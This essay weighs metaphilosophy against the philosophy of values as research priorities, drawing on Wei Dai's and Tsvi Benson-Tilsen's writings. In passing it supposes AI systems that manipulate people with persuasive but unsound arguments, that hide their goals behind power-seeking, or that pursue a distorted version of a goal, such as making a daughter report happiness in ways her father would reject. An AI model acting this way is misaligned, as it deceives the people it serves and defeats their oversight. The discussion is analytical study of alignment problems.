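# Metaphilosophy or the philosophy of values: which is the better target for further research

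## The question and the terms it uses

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how philosophical reasoning works and how it can make progress. The philosophy of values includes normative ethics, axiology, metaethics and the question of what values are in a mind. Someone planning the next few years of philosophical research could ask which subject would be more useful to study. Wei Dai and another commenter took opposite sides on this in a discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members write about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Dai is a computer engineer. According to *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Forethought's podcast interview with him, he became known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency systems and has long contributed to AI safety, decision theory and metaphilosophy.

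### The exchange

In an earlier essay, Dai argued that philosophy is extremely slow, so philosophers do best to work on methods that handle a whole class of problems at once, such as logic and the scientific method. It then occurred to him that developing these methods might have been a mistake. As a longtermist, he gave great weight to the distant future, and on that view the order in which fields advance can matter a good deal.

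Dai argued that logic, mathematical proof and scientific method permanently sped up science and technology, because anyone can copy these methods once they are written down. In his view, philosophy benefited only temporarily. The groups that invented the methods happened to be better than average at philosophy, and the power they gained from science let them spread their culture, but other parties are now catching up. Dai named China and AI systems, both of which he thought could plausibly become strong in science and technology without becoming strong in philosophy. He wrote that he wished earlier philosophers had solved metaphilosophy first or kept their other methods secret, though he added that he was not entirely serious.

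A commenter replied that trying to understand what values are might have been the better direction, and called the current understanding of them "pre-Socratic". Dai disagreed, arguing that philosophers have worked on values for a very long time and much less on metaphilosophy, and asked for the reasons behind the suggestion. The commenter answered that hardly anyone has addressed the specific question of what values are. The exchange dates from March 2023 or later, since one participant links to an essay from that month.

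Dai and his opponent were answering slightly different questions. His opponent asked what philosophers should have built over the past two and a half thousand years, while Dai addressed how hard progress is now. A person could agree with both, and think that the ancients should have started with the nature of values but that a philosopher with a free year today should spend it on metaphilosophy. Another participant objected that nobody could have understood values without mathematics and logic, and Dai's opponent replied that Darwin needed little mathematics to find the core of evolution by natural selection. This dispute has little bearing on what to do next, because the mathematics and logic now exist.

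### Metaphilosophy in two senses

In academic philosophy, "metaphilosophy" covers questions about the aims, methods and progress of philosophy. Suppose a man glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Most readers judge that he does not know what time it is. One question about method is whether this judgement is evidence about what knowledge is, or only about how people use the word "know". Another metaphilosophical question is whether philosophers can make progress while they go on disagreeing. An academic who works on such questions can reasonably finish with a description of what philosophers do, or with the conclusion that they have no single method.

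Dai uses "solving metaphilosophy" in a narrower and more demanding sense, to mean understanding philosophical reasoning well enough to do it reliably, or to tell when somebody has done it well. He distinguishes this from philosophical competence, a person's or AI system's ability to reach good answers to philosophical questions. Someone can have this competence without the understanding, just as a child can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. Dai still thinks solving metaphilosophy is the best way to improve the philosophical competence of AI systems.

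Half of Dai's aim is to reproduce the reasoning. An introductory web page, *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?*, describes the worry behind this aim, which is that an AI could hold bad philosophical assumptions about ethics, decision theory or infinity and still have enough practical intelligence to cause an existential disaster. Humans have made progress in philosophy but have no algorithm that guarantees more of it. According to the page, Dai proposes to understand metaphilosophical questions well enough to write down a formal method for making progress, which programmers could build into a "white-box" AI, one whose reasoning they specified openly.

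The other half is to check the reasoning. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running collection of his short posts, Dai suggests that defending people against persuasion and manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy. He does not explain the link, but presumably a listener who faces a very skilled arguer needs some way to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive. Checking reasoning might be much easier than reproducing it. A reader can often follow a mathematical proof that she could never have found, though it is an open question how far philosophy resembles mathematics in this.

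On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai sets a still higher standard for the breakthrough he thinks certain problems about the long-run future need. Philosophers would have to find the right way to deliberate about topics like values, and explain it so convincingly that everyone ended up agreeing. The second condition is strong, because researchers might find a reliable method, recognise it as reliable, and still fail to convince everyone else.

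Dai's opponent thought metaphilosophy might be a badly neglected investment, but added that their idea of it differed so much from Dai's that they and Dai might not be talking about the same thing. Some of the disagreement over which subject to choose may therefore be about what "metaphilosophy" means.

### Four questions about values

Normative ethics is the study of which acts are right and why. One of its questions is whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare him distress.

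Axiology is the study of what is good and which outcomes are better than others. One of its standing puzzles is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Through steps that each look harmless, one can argue that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a much smaller population of people who all live very well. Most people find this hard to accept, but it has been surprisingly difficult to say which step is wrong.

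Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, and anti-realists deny it. A dispute in the comments under one of Dai's short posts shows how easily ethics and metaethics get mixed up. One commenter said that ethical realism is false and that no system of ethics is the correct one. Another replied that this is itself a metaethical statement, and that anyone who believes it must therefore be a realist about metaethics. The statement is metaethical, but believing it makes someone a realist about metaethics only in the sense that they think there is a fact about whether moral facts exist. They can still consistently think that there are no moral facts, just as someone can deny that there are witches and think the denial is true. The first commenter was not persuaded,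 and doubted that metaethics deserves its own name, since people made such claims for centuries and called it all ethics.

A separate question is what it is for a mind to have a value at all. Suppose a woman cares about honesty. A normative ethicist may ask whether she is right to put it above kindness, and a metaethicist may ask what would make the answer true. One can also ask what in her does the caring, how it guides her actions, and why it survives when she meets situations she had no concept of when she acquired it. Dai's opponent described this as a search for "the driving engine", as opposed to the rules, the outcomes or the way of making decisions. Under the same short post by Dai, a commenter who wants a general theory of agents argued that talking about values means little without looking at their function inside an agent's mind, and that one cannot cleanly separate them from decisions,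 beliefs and learning.

This last question is close to psychology. An investigator could answer it for both a murderer and a saint without learning which of them to imitate. Conversely, a complete and correct list of right and wrong acts would not explain how any creature comes to be motivated by it.

Much of the disagreement in the thread is about whether academic philosophers have studied what values are. Dai had assumed that the question belongs to metaethics, which has a long literature. His opponent thinks that literature doesn't address it, and a third participant thinks philosophers have studied it for centuries under the name of desire. In a separate discussion, a correspondent of Dai's described academic metaethics in a way that helps explain the disagreement. He said that metaethicists mostly approach morality by analysing moral language, and that they may conclude that value reduces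 to something like desires or conscious states without giving the details of the reduction. If that is a fair picture, a philosopher can truthfully say that the nature of value has been studied at length, even though someone who wants to know how values operate in a mind may learn very little from the work.

### Where the fields overlap

How people should reason about their values is a question for both subjects, and reflective equilibrium is the clearest example. A person who uses this method adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they agree. She might begin with the principle that one should always produce the best outcome, notice that it would permit framing an innocent man to prevent a riot, and then either qualify the principle or give up her judgement that framing him is wrong. Moral philosophers use the method constantly. Whether it leads to reliable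 conclusions, or only makes a person's existing opinions consistent, is a question about philosophical method and therefore part of metaphilosophy.

Dai was not sure that the question of how humans or AIs should reason about values has an academic name, but he classed it as metaphilosophy because metaphilosophy covers all philosophical reasoning. His correspondent noted that many metaethicists would not consider it their job to explain how one can know which values are right. Dai's classification is reasonable, but it slightly favours his side, because if every improvement in moral reasoning counts as metaphilosophy, the philosophy of values is left with the problems that such reasoning has so far failed to settle.

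In a further discussion with Dai, a researcher working on a theory of agency argued that doing metaphilosophy well is a cognitive process, so a good enough theory of cognition should explain how to do it. On that view, an account of how minds work would include an account of good philosophical reasoning as well as an account of values.

Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), holds that the philosophy of philosophy is part of philosophy, like the philosophy of anything else. He avoids the word "metaphilosophy" because it suggests a vantage point above the subject. If he is right, metaphilosophy can be solved only by philosophical reasoning, and that work would presumably suffer from the slowness that Dai complains of. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, another LessWrong post, took the worry about boundaries further, calling the concept "so hopelessly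 broad" that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem arrives at it.

The two fields overlap but can still be compared. Work on the repugnant conclusion is clearly about values, and work on whether judgements about stopped clocks are evidence is clearly about method. But a project on how to weigh conflicting moral intuitions belongs to both, so any claim about how much work each field has received depends on where one counts such projects.

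### Tractability, value and the next unit of work

Dai's answer to his opponent compares the two subjects on tractability and on value. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of additional work can be expected to bring. Dai inferred from the long record of work on values that further progress there is probably hard, and said the difficulty of metaphilosophy is much less certain. He also thought a solution to metaphilosophy would be worth more, because it would make all other philosophical problems easier. A person could accept one comparison and reject the other, for instance by thinking metaphilosophy far more valuable but close to hopeless.

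Both comparisons concern marginal work, the next unit of work as distinct from all the work done so far. Let P(w) be the probability that philosophers solve a problem after w years of work in total, and let V be what a solution would be worth. One more year then has an expected value of roughly

P′(w) × V,

where P′(w) is the amount by which that extra year raises the probability. With invented figures, suppose that another year on some problem about values raises the chance of solving it by 1 in 10,000, and that another year on metaphilosophy raises the chance of solving that by 1 in 50,000. Metaphilosophy is then the better choice only if its solution is worth more than five times as much. The total w matters only for what it reveals about the slope at the present point. A field with a distinguished past can have a flat slope because the easy results are gone, and a field that nobody has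 touched can have one because nobody knows how to begin.

Neglectedness is how little work a problem has received relative to its importance. Effective altruists often compare causes by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness. With tractability defined as the progress that a given amount of extra work will bring, this would count the same consideration twice. Neglectedness is better treated as evidence about tractability, though it can mislead, since researchers sometimes leave a problem alone because they have good reason to think it intractable.

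Dai compared the value of *solving* each subject, but a year of extra work will almost always produce a partial result instead. A partial theory of philosophical method may be of little use, or it may already catch a common type of error. The usefulness of a partial theory of what values are is just as uncertain. Timing also matters. Dai thinks that metaphilosophy may take at least several decades. A commenter replied that the question should be whether some particular piece of progress is needed by a certain date, even if the whole field need not be finished by then. Dai based his estimate on comparable fields, and one of the two he named was metaethics. Using the record of metaethics to predict progress in metaphilosophy is slightly at odds with his claim that the difficulty of metaphilosophy is much more uncertain than that of values.

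People have given three answers to this question. Dai would work on metaphilosophy, because fewer people have tried it and success would help with every other philosophical problem. His opponent would work on values, because hardly anyone has asked what they are. Others would put neither first, because metaphilosophy is too broad to be a single target and philosophers encounter its questions anyway when they work hard on particular problems.

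## The case for metaphilosophy

Dai made his case in three sentences of a comment and left the conclusion implicit. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Values have long been a main focus of philosophy, and people outside universities discuss them constantly too.
2. Metaphilosophy has received much less attention.
3. So further progress on values is probably hard, while the difficulty of metaphilosophy is much more uncertain.
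4. A solution to metaphilosophy would be worth more, because it would make all other philosophical problems easier, including those about values.
5. So metaphilosophy is the better subject to work on next.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims about history that anyone could test by counting publications and researchers. Premise 3 is an inference from that history, and it depends on the further assumption that when many able people have worked on a subject for a long time without settling it, the next piece of work will probably achieve little. Premise 4 is a prediction about how much a better grasp of method would help with particular problems. It doesn't depend on the history, and only experience could confirm it.

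Dai doesn't explain why uncertainty about difficulty should count in favour of metaphilosophy. A philosopher with only one year to spend should choose the field with the higher average chance of a result. Uncertainty becomes useful if she can try one field and then switch to the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's work on values has a 2 per cent chance of producing an important result. For metaphilosophy, there is a one-in-five probability that the chance is 8 per cent, and otherwise it is zero. The average for metaphilosophy is then 1.6 per cent, which is lower than for values.

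But suppose she has ten years, and can tell after the first whether metaphilosophy is tractable. If she starts there and moves to values if it isn't, she can expect 0.016 results from the first year and 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.032 from each of the other nine, or about 0.30 in all. Ten years on values would give her 0.20. The whole advantage comes from finding out early whether metaphilosophy is tractable.

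Dai had given a different version of the argument in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010). People who want to build a powerful AI that is safe for humanity, he wrote, seem to have to solve either metaphilosophy or most of the outstanding problems in philosophy, and to do it within decades. He was not optimistic, but called metaphilosophy "slightly easier, or at least less effort has already been spent on it". This version compares metaphilosophy with most of philosophy, of which values are only a part. As a single general problem, metaphilosophy is more plausibly the more tractable option when the alternative is a long list of particular problems than when it is ethics alone.

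### Philosophy as a slow, general method

Premise 4 is more plausible given Dai's picture of philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do when they face a confusing question and have no established method for answering it. For example, a chemist has a procedure for measuring the lead in a water sample, but someone who wonders whether insects matter morally can only think and argue.

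Dai connects this with the ability to generalise. When a machine-learning system receives an input unlike anything in its training data, it tends to extrapolate more or less at random. Humans sometimes notice that a situation is unfamiliar and feel confused, and Dai thinks philosophical reasoning may then let them extend their ideas in a principled way. One of his examples is whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an enormous number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye.

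As far as Dai can tell, philosophy may work on any problem, but a person can spend a lifetime on one problem without gaining much confidence in an answer. He would therefore rather use philosophy to find faster methods, and he thinks philosophers could now look for a faster method that works on philosophy itself.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that philosophers are good at asking questions and at separating out manageable pieces for some science to work on, but very bad at finding answers. If he is right, metaphilosophy could at best teach people to divide up questions more skilfully, which might be useful but is much less than Dai hopes for.

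Dai also contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can settle a dispute, perhaps after another round or two to find and fix its flaws. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument that would settle every problem. If so, checking philosophical reasoning may not be much easier than producing it, which is a problem for anyone who wants metaphilosophy mainly as a defence against persuasive but unsound arguments.

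The contrast also suggests a limit to how much a solution could help. Logicians understand very well what a proof is, yet a mathematician may still need decades to find one. Philosophers might likewise come to understand their method completely and still solve most of their problems as slowly as before. Dai's argument works only if a good part of the slowness comes from not understanding the method, and it isn't clear how much does.

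Dai also compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints its answer and stops. A General Turing Machine can revise what it has printed, and it solves a problem if its output eventually stops changing and is correct. An observer never knows whether the current output is final. Dai thinks philosophers are in much the same position, since a new argument can always change their minds.

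This comparison fits badly with premise 3. If nobody can tell a final answer from a provisional one, philosophers could still be arguing about values even if one of the existing theories were already correct. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence of how far they are from a correct theory.

Someone who owned such a machine and had no other way to solve important problems would want to find out how it works and build copies, or guard it carefully if she couldn't. For Dai, metaphilosophy is the attempt to find out how it works. He suggests a rough model with three parts. A philosopher proposes ideas and arguments, evaluates the ones she already has, and changes in the process, so that she later proposes and accepts different things. These changes are hard to observe. Someone can read Parfit and come to prefer a different kind of argument without being able to explain the change. Dai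 doubts that an AI could learn all of this by imitation, partly because examples of new philosophical ideas are scarce and partly because the changes in the philosopher are hidden.

Another commenter said he didn't see how anyone could know they had solved metaphilosophy. He suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and gaining confidence if they kept agreeing with each other and with human reasoners. Dai replied that the models might all fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought of yet. He wants an understanding of philosophy at least as good as the present understanding of mathematics and science.

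Dai made the same point in 2026 to a writer who leaned towards Williamson's view that philosophy is one more science. Scientific inference has a formal theory, Solomonoff induction, which Dai considers far from complete but usable. He challenged the writer to propose a similar theory for philosophy. No such theory exists, though this could mean that few people have looked for one or that there is none to find.

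### Why evolved creatures can do philosophy

Solomonoff induction is also at the centre of the puzzle in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. It begins with what mathematicians call the universal prior, a starting set of probabilities for every hypothesis that a computer program could express. A hypothesis whose shortest program is L bits long gets a weight of roughly 2^(−L), so simpler hypotheses start out as more probable. The agent then updates on evidence e by Bayes's rule:

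P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

Suppose the world contains a device that answers questions no computer program can answer. The universal prior gives this hypothesis a probability of zero, and since the rule multiplies by P(h), no amount of evidence can raise it. A human who watched the device for long enough might begin to suspect the truth, but an agent that followed the formula never would, even if it were highly intelligent in most respects. Dai claims more generally that such an agent could not realise that its own prior was wrong.

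Humans seem able to find fault with their own methods. Dai's example is the history of probability and decision theory. People began with no concept of probability, then studied gambles and expected value, and later developed subjective probability, Bayesian updating and the universal prior. More recently, some have come to suspect that even these are wrong or incomplete. This ability could not have evolved in anticipation of a later need, and it is hard to see what use foragers or early farmers had for it.

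Dai offered three possible explanations. Philosophical ability might be almost universal among possible minds, and the formula-following agent a strange exception. Evolution might have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else. Or it might be very rare, and humans were lucky to get it. He did not know how to tell which was right.

A comment on the 2019 essay gives some support to the idea of a side effect. The commenter suggested that a mind feels confused when new evidence makes its beliefs less definite. Someone who has seen a coin land heads a thousand times will be sure that it always does. If it then lands tails, she becomes less sure, and does better to investigate than to keep betting as before. Evolution would plausibly favour a feeling that prompted her to investigate. This explains how a creature might notice that something is wrong, but not how it could invent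 a better theory of probability.

The value of metaphilosophy depends partly on how common the ability to do philosophy is among intelligent minds. If almost any intelligent mind can do it, AI systems will probably learn to do it without much help from metaphilosophers. If the ability is a rare accident, people may have to understand it before they can reproduce it in AI systems.

In the same post, Dai gave a reason to think values are the harder subject. If the universal prior is wrong, it seems to be wrong for any mind. But Dai wrote that in ethics, objective truth either doesn't exist or is much harder to find, and that it is difficult to do better than to identify morality with a huge mass of computation particular to human minds. A theory of values might then have to include a lot of untidy human detail, while a theory of good reasoning could be compact.

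I find this less convincing than it first appears.

What counts as good philosophical reasoning is a question about how one ought to think, and Dai noted that rationality and morality are both "ought" questions. The standards of good philosophy could depend on human peculiarities as much as ethics does.

### Dai's route to the subject

Dai came to metaphilosophy by repeatedly asking what lay behind the subject he was studying. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, posted in September 2023, he recalls that he became interested in science at about ten and in the philosophy of science at about fifteen. At twenty he found what seemed an elegant solution to the philosophy of science in Bayesian probability and the universal prior. This left some odd puzzles, such as what probabilities a person should assign after being copied. At about twenty-five he turned to decision theory for clues, because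 he understood probability to come from it. Ten years later he reasoned that decision theory comes from philosophers trying to do philosophy, and began to ask what doing philosophy consists of.

These moves had mixed results for Dai. Moving from the philosophy of science to probability gave him an answer he found satisfying, at least for a time. But he left both probability and decision theory with their hardest problems unsolved, after he and others had made some progress. At about forty-five he wrote that he was not making much progress on metaphilosophy by himself and was not sure how hard it was. One person's lack of progress is weak evidence about a whole field. Still, the advantage of trying an uncertain field depends on learning fairly soon whether it is tractable, and after ten years of interest Dai still did not know.

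He believes that anyone who starts from a nontrivial problem and keeps asking such questions will arrive at metaphilosophy, but he found that almost nobody else had. He estimated that 90 to 99 per cent of the remaining people dropped out at each step. Taken literally, over the four steps from science to metaphilosophy, this leaves between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million of the people who began with an interest in science.

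Dai also described the positions of four people he knew, without naming them, to show why those concerned with AI safety were not working on the subject:

- One expected that an early, well-behaved AI would make it possible to run human minds on computers, and that those minds could then deal with the philosophy.
- Another had an unpublished idea for making AI systems philosophically competent, was fairly sure it would work, and was too busy to discuss it.
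- A third kept metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other things.
- The last thought it important and too neglected, but felt better suited to another problem.

According to Dai, none of the four had tried metaphilosophy and given up. This helps his argument, because their neglect of the problem is then little evidence that it is hopeless. But four acquaintances are a very small sample.

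### Harm, status and agreement

Dai also chose metaphilosophy out of caution. In the comments on the 2023 post, he wrote that studying it seemed less likely to make things worse than any other AI-related work he could do. He had begun to think so as early as 2012, and he mentioned how much harm people have done in the name of good.

This is a good reason to prefer metaphilosophy to work that might speed up a dangerous technology. It is a weaker reason to prefer it to the philosophy of values, which is not obviously more dangerous than metaphilosophy. One could argue that people who become convinced of a moral theory sometimes act on it with terrible results, while few people do anything drastic because of a theory of method. Dai hints at this but doesn't develop it. Metaphilosophy isn't clearly safe by his own standards either, since he half-seriously wishes that earlier philosophers had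 kept their methods secret. A partial theory of philosophical reasoning might mainly help people, or AI systems, to sound convincing.

Dai also thinks that disputes about values are partly contests for status. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a November 2025 list of problems he has tried to make clear to others, he writes that human morality often results from status games that amplify random aspects of human value. Elsewhere he says that morality seems to serve people as a tool for cooperation, a weapon against rivals and a status game, in which ordinary people gain status by displaying virtue and philosophers by displaying intelligence or sophistication. Hardly anyone wants to admit to holding a moral view for status, because the admission would lower their status, so people tend to leave this part of morality out of the discussion.

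If Dai is right, arguments about values are unusually hard to conduct openly. Metaphilosophy may suffer less, because a debate about whether judgements about stopped clocks are evidence gives people little chance to look virtuous. But philosophers can still use such a debate to look clever, and Dai himself says the game takes that form among them. He also fears that the problem may be unfixable whatever other philosophical advances people make, in which case solving metaphilosophy might do little to improve moral debate.

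Dai's remaining reason is that metaphilosophy might produce agreement. In a warning to AI safety researchers not to rely on metaethical theories they had invented themselves, he suggested that someone might make a breakthrough in metaphilosophy that everyone could accept as correct after extensive review, and that philosophers could then use it to speed up work in every other field. A reader found it odd to discourage home-made metaethics while encouraging home-made metaphilosophy. Dai replied that he objected only to building something important on new ideas in either field too soon. He compared this to cryptography, where experts may invent new ciphers but should not deploy them until other experts have tried to break them.

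The reader still wanted to know why universal agreement was a more realistic hope in metaphilosophy than in metaethics. Dai answered that people have worked on metaethics much more, so it is less likely to have an undiscovered easy idea that everyone would accept. This answer repeats premise 3, and Dai gives no separate reason to think that people would agree more readily about method than about morals.

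People with opposed moral views could accept a method before they knew which of them it favoured, as the parties to a lawsuit can accept rules of evidence before the trial. But once the method began to produce moral conclusions, the losing side would have a motive to reject it. Dai himself points out that philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem can judge it very differently, and the same could easily happen with a literature on method. It is also unclear how much agreement a good future requires. In 2026 Forethought's interviewer and Dai discussed whether philosophers need to converge at all, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

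### What Dai has said more recently

Dai has become less hopeful about solving metaphilosophy. In 2010 he thought that easy results might be within reach, because so few people had thought seriously about the subject. In his warning about metaethics, he said that a breakthrough everyone would accept was not very likely in metaphilosophy either, but that it was perhaps worth a try for people with a very strong comparative advantage in the subject. He argues that the work may take decades, and so may not be finished in time without a long pause in AI development.

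In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai also wrote that more philosophers should work on the philosophical problems connected with AI safety, but that tackling them directly is very hard and probably not the best use of their time. He would rather they made the problems understandable to AI researchers and decision-makers. A philosopher with a free year who followed this advice might spend it explaining to others why metaphilosophy and the philosophy of values are both unsolved, rather than researching either.

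His account of the goal has also become more modest. In 2026 he described metaphilosophy as several projects, some more ambitious than others. A researcher might look for what philosophical problems have in common, or find an explicit method for some of them. The most ambitious project is to formalise all of philosophy, which Dai said may be impossible because there may be no method that solves every problem. Researchers could still try to understand what humans do when they make slow progress on confusing questions. These smaller aims are more plausible, but premise 4 requires metaphilosophy to help with *all* other philosophical problems, and a method for some of them would not do that.

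If anything, he has become more convinced that the subject is important. He now calls it "enormously risky" to go through the transition to advanced AI without either solving metaphilosophy or making AI systems able to reach correct philosophical conclusions by themselves. He wants a pause in AI development, during which people would work on metaphilosophy, among other things.

He still ranks metaphilosophy above the philosophy of values, because he thinks a breakthrough that everyone accepts is much less likely in any other philosophical field. But when asked what he would want from AI systems if a pause proved impossible, he said that humans are terrible at both philosophy and high-level strategy, and that in that case it might be more important for an AI to be competent at strategy than at philosophy.

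## The case for the philosophy of values

Dai's opponent in the LessWrong thread wants to know what in a mind drives it towards some things and away from others, and he denies that philosophers have long worked on this question about values. If he is right, hardly anyone has tried to answer it, so the long record of moral philosophy is no evidence that it is hard.

The opponent is evidently Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who publishes essays on minds and AI under the name tsvibt. Many of the essays concern AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He uses their unusual vocabulary, and when other participants ask what he means, he replies mostly with links to the essays.

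### Why earlier philosophers could leave the question alone

Benson-Tilsen's explanation is that values depend to an extreme degree on the rest of the mind that has them. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she wants a quiet evening. He understands that she would still want to hear about a fire in the building, and that she wouldn't poison the neighbour's dog to stop it barking. He knows this without being told because he sometimes wants a quiet evening too, and has much the same fears and attachments as she has.

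Philosophers could rely on their readers in the same way. They examined a part of this shared background when a problem made them doubt it, and took the rest for granted. Benson-Tilsen thinks this was reasonable for humans writing to other humans.

He calls this kind of understanding "gemini modeling", after the Latin word for twins, and describes it more exactly in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023). Suppose E is something in a mind, such as a wish, and C is the context that the rest of the mind gives it. An observer understands E well if she has a twin of it, E′, in a context C′ similar enough to C for E′ to work as E does. If C then changes and C′ doesn't, E′ will mislead her, even though E is the same. A programmer has the same problem when a colleague rewrites a function that her code uses, and the code then behaves differently although she hasn't changed it.

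Benson-Tilsen names two cases in which people can't rely on a shared background. One is a mind very unlike a human's, such as an advanced AI. People want such an AI partly so that it will discover things no human knows. In *The voyage of novelty*, he uses "novelty" for understanding that doesn't readily translate into anything already in a mind. The "voyage" is a long creative search that keeps adding novelty. He compares someone observing such a mind to a layman listening to set theorists. The layman can tell that they are reasoning, but not whether the reasoning is valid or what follows from it.

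An observer may also be unable to tell what goal an AI's reasoning serves. She would learn very little about what a stranger wants by watching him earn money, learn new skills and make powerful friends, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. But if the stranger is human, she can at least guess his goals from her own.

The other case is human values that people pursue in good but unnatural ways. Benson-Tilsen mentions governments, teams and "superhuman devotion to a personal mission". A century after a hospital was founded to heal the sick, when its staff has changed many times, it may still heal people or it may mainly serve its own budget. Nobody can find out which by imagining being a hospital. A person who has worked for forty years to end one disease is a less extreme example, but her admirers' experience of wanting things is probably a poor guide to what she would sacrifice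 to that end.

The claim of neglect is weaker for institutions than for AI. Sociologists have long studied how organisations drift from their purposes. Robert Michels argued in 1911 that even democratic socialist parties come under the control of a few leaders who look after their own positions. That work is not usually called philosophy of values, and it doesn't amount to a general theory, but it would be a mistake to ignore it in new research on the question.

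Benson-Tilsen wishes philosophers had developed an "organology, physiology, medicine, and medical enhancement" of values over the past two and a half thousand years, finding out what the parts are, how they work together, what goes wrong and how to improve them. Instead, he thinks, an unusually wise person occasionally appears, gets a little further than most, and dies leaving only a superficial record for others to use. He hopes that a proper theory of values would save people who want to become wiser from starting over, just as doctors don't have to rediscover the circulation of the blood.

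### What the research would study

*Human wanting* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023) starts from what people ordinarily assume when they say somebody deeply wants something. Suppose a father wants his daughter to be happy. If she ends up unhappy, this will usually be because making her happy was difficult or would have required too great a sacrifice. He will use what he learns to help her, and if he can't help, he will try to become able to. He won't drug her into permanent bliss, since he understands that this isn't the kind of happiness he wanted for her. He won't pretend to care for years and then abandon her at the last moment, and he will stand up for her against other people. All this will remain true as he ages and changes his opinions, and if he notices his concern fading, he will try to restore it.

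These features don't have to go together. An AI could be very effective at making the daughter report happiness, and keep at it for decades, but interpret "happy" in a way that would horrify her father. Someone who saw only its effectiveness and said that the AI *wanted* her to be happy would probably assume it had the other features too. Benson-Tilsen doubts that all the features coexist even in humans, and doubts it more for other minds. Part of his proposed research is to find out which features depend on each other, and why.

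Human wants also vary widely, and the same essay lists many of the ways they differ. Some are as small as wanting to get out of wet socks, and others concern everyone who will ever live. A person can want two logically incompatible things, or want something only while she is at work. She can also want not to have one of her wants. Some wants survive a complete change in a person's worldview, while others collapse, as they have for many people who lost their religious faith. An account of rational choice can treat most of these wants as preferences of different strengths, but Benson-Tilsen expects this to leave out most of what he wants to explain.

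His more recent essay *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) illustrates the problem better than the list does. If the people of a country value parliamentary government, they want a parliament to decide on budgets and laws, including ones that nobody has thought of yet, but they don't thereby favour any particular budget or law. One could in principle work out a ranking of possible futures from this value, but only by finding out what the parliament would decide in each case, which might require simulating its debates in full. Benson-Tilsen calls this a process value, because it concerns how to decide.

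Now suppose someone invents a technology that members of parliament don't understand and that gives great power to whoever controls it. Parliament may still deal competently with every matter that comes before it. But the people who control the technology have no reason to bring their decisions to parliament, and before long they can ignore or replace it. The invention might even be a new way of thinking. If parliament tried to ban it, users could disguise what they were doing unless the police understood it well enough to recognise it.

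Benson-Tilsen concludes that a process value can last only if it extends to things that its holders had no concepts for when they acquired it. A researcher could then ask what, in the members or in the country, makes the value extend or fail to extend to a new matter. The example doesn't answer that. Historians and political scientists could say a good deal about parliaments that lost power in roughly this way, but the same question applies to any mind that keeps learning, and it is much less clear who has studied it there. In *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values*, Benson-Tilsen asks whether a mind can gain a great deal of understanding without a change in its values.

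He also asks where in a mind a value is located. He thinks each human value is at present spread across many parts of the mind, which makes it harder to find and inspect than a single separate part would be. Friendship consists partly of noticing a friend in a crowd, remembering what he finds funny, and habits that work better when he is there. Each of these helps sustain the others, so catching sight of a neglected friend in the street can revive the whole friendship. If a surgeon could remove all of them and leave only a feeling of warmth, the feeling would probably soon fade.

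He then suggests, more boldly, that this may be true of values in any mind. He argues that to like blueberries, one has to know what they are, and one learns that by seeing and handling them, so the hands, or some substitute for them, are part of the liking. This seems to confuse how a person acquires a value with what the value is. A woman who lost her hands would still like blueberries. Benson-Tilsen would answer that something must still connect her liking to actual blueberries. That is true, but a connection between two things needn't be part of either. He leaves the general question open. The answer matters in practice because engineers could hope to inspect or set a value that was one separate part of an AI, but would have much more trouble with one spread across everything the AI had learned.

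### The objection that philosophers call it desire

One participant in the thread admitted that he didn't know what "trying to understand what values are" meant, and asked for a statement of the problem without the word "values". Benson-Tilsen said he couldn't give one, and that this was part of the problem. The participant then argued that philosophers had studied the subject under the name of desire and had made a lot of progress since the pre-Socratics.

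Aristotle described a practical syllogism, which is reasoning that ends in action. For example, a man thinks that he should taste everything sweet, sees that something is sweet, and tastes it. Hume held that beliefs and desires are independent, so that no belief about the world can move a person to act unless he also wants something. Later philosophers explained the difference between beliefs and desires by direction of fit. If a shopper comes home with margarine when her list has butter on it, the mistake is in what she bought. If a detective following her writes down "butter", the mistake is in his notes. A desire is like her list, because the world is supposed to change to match it, while a belief is like the detective's notes, which are supposed to match the world.

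Richard Jeffrey gave desire a mathematical form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, earlier theorists such as Leonard Savage assigned probabilities to states or events and utilities to consequences, while Jeffrey assigned both probability and desirability to possible worlds, complete ways that things might be. The desirability of a proposition A is then an average over the worlds w in which it is true:

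des(A) = Σ P(w | A) × des(w).

Suppose a man values a dry walk at 10 and a wet walk at 2, and thinks a walk has a 75 per cent chance of being dry and a 25 per cent chance of being wet. The desirability of going for a walk is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.

Benson-Tilsen replied that someone had surely said something about some part of the subject, but that nobody had said nearly enough. He suggested trying to solve AI alignment as a way to find out how inadequate the existing theories are. Jeffrey's theory illustrates what he could mean. The man can use it to calculate the value of a walk from the values of dry and wet walks, but he must supply those himself. Jeffrey doesn't explain what in the man makes a dry walk worth 10, or what would happen to that number if the man came to understand walks in completely new terms.

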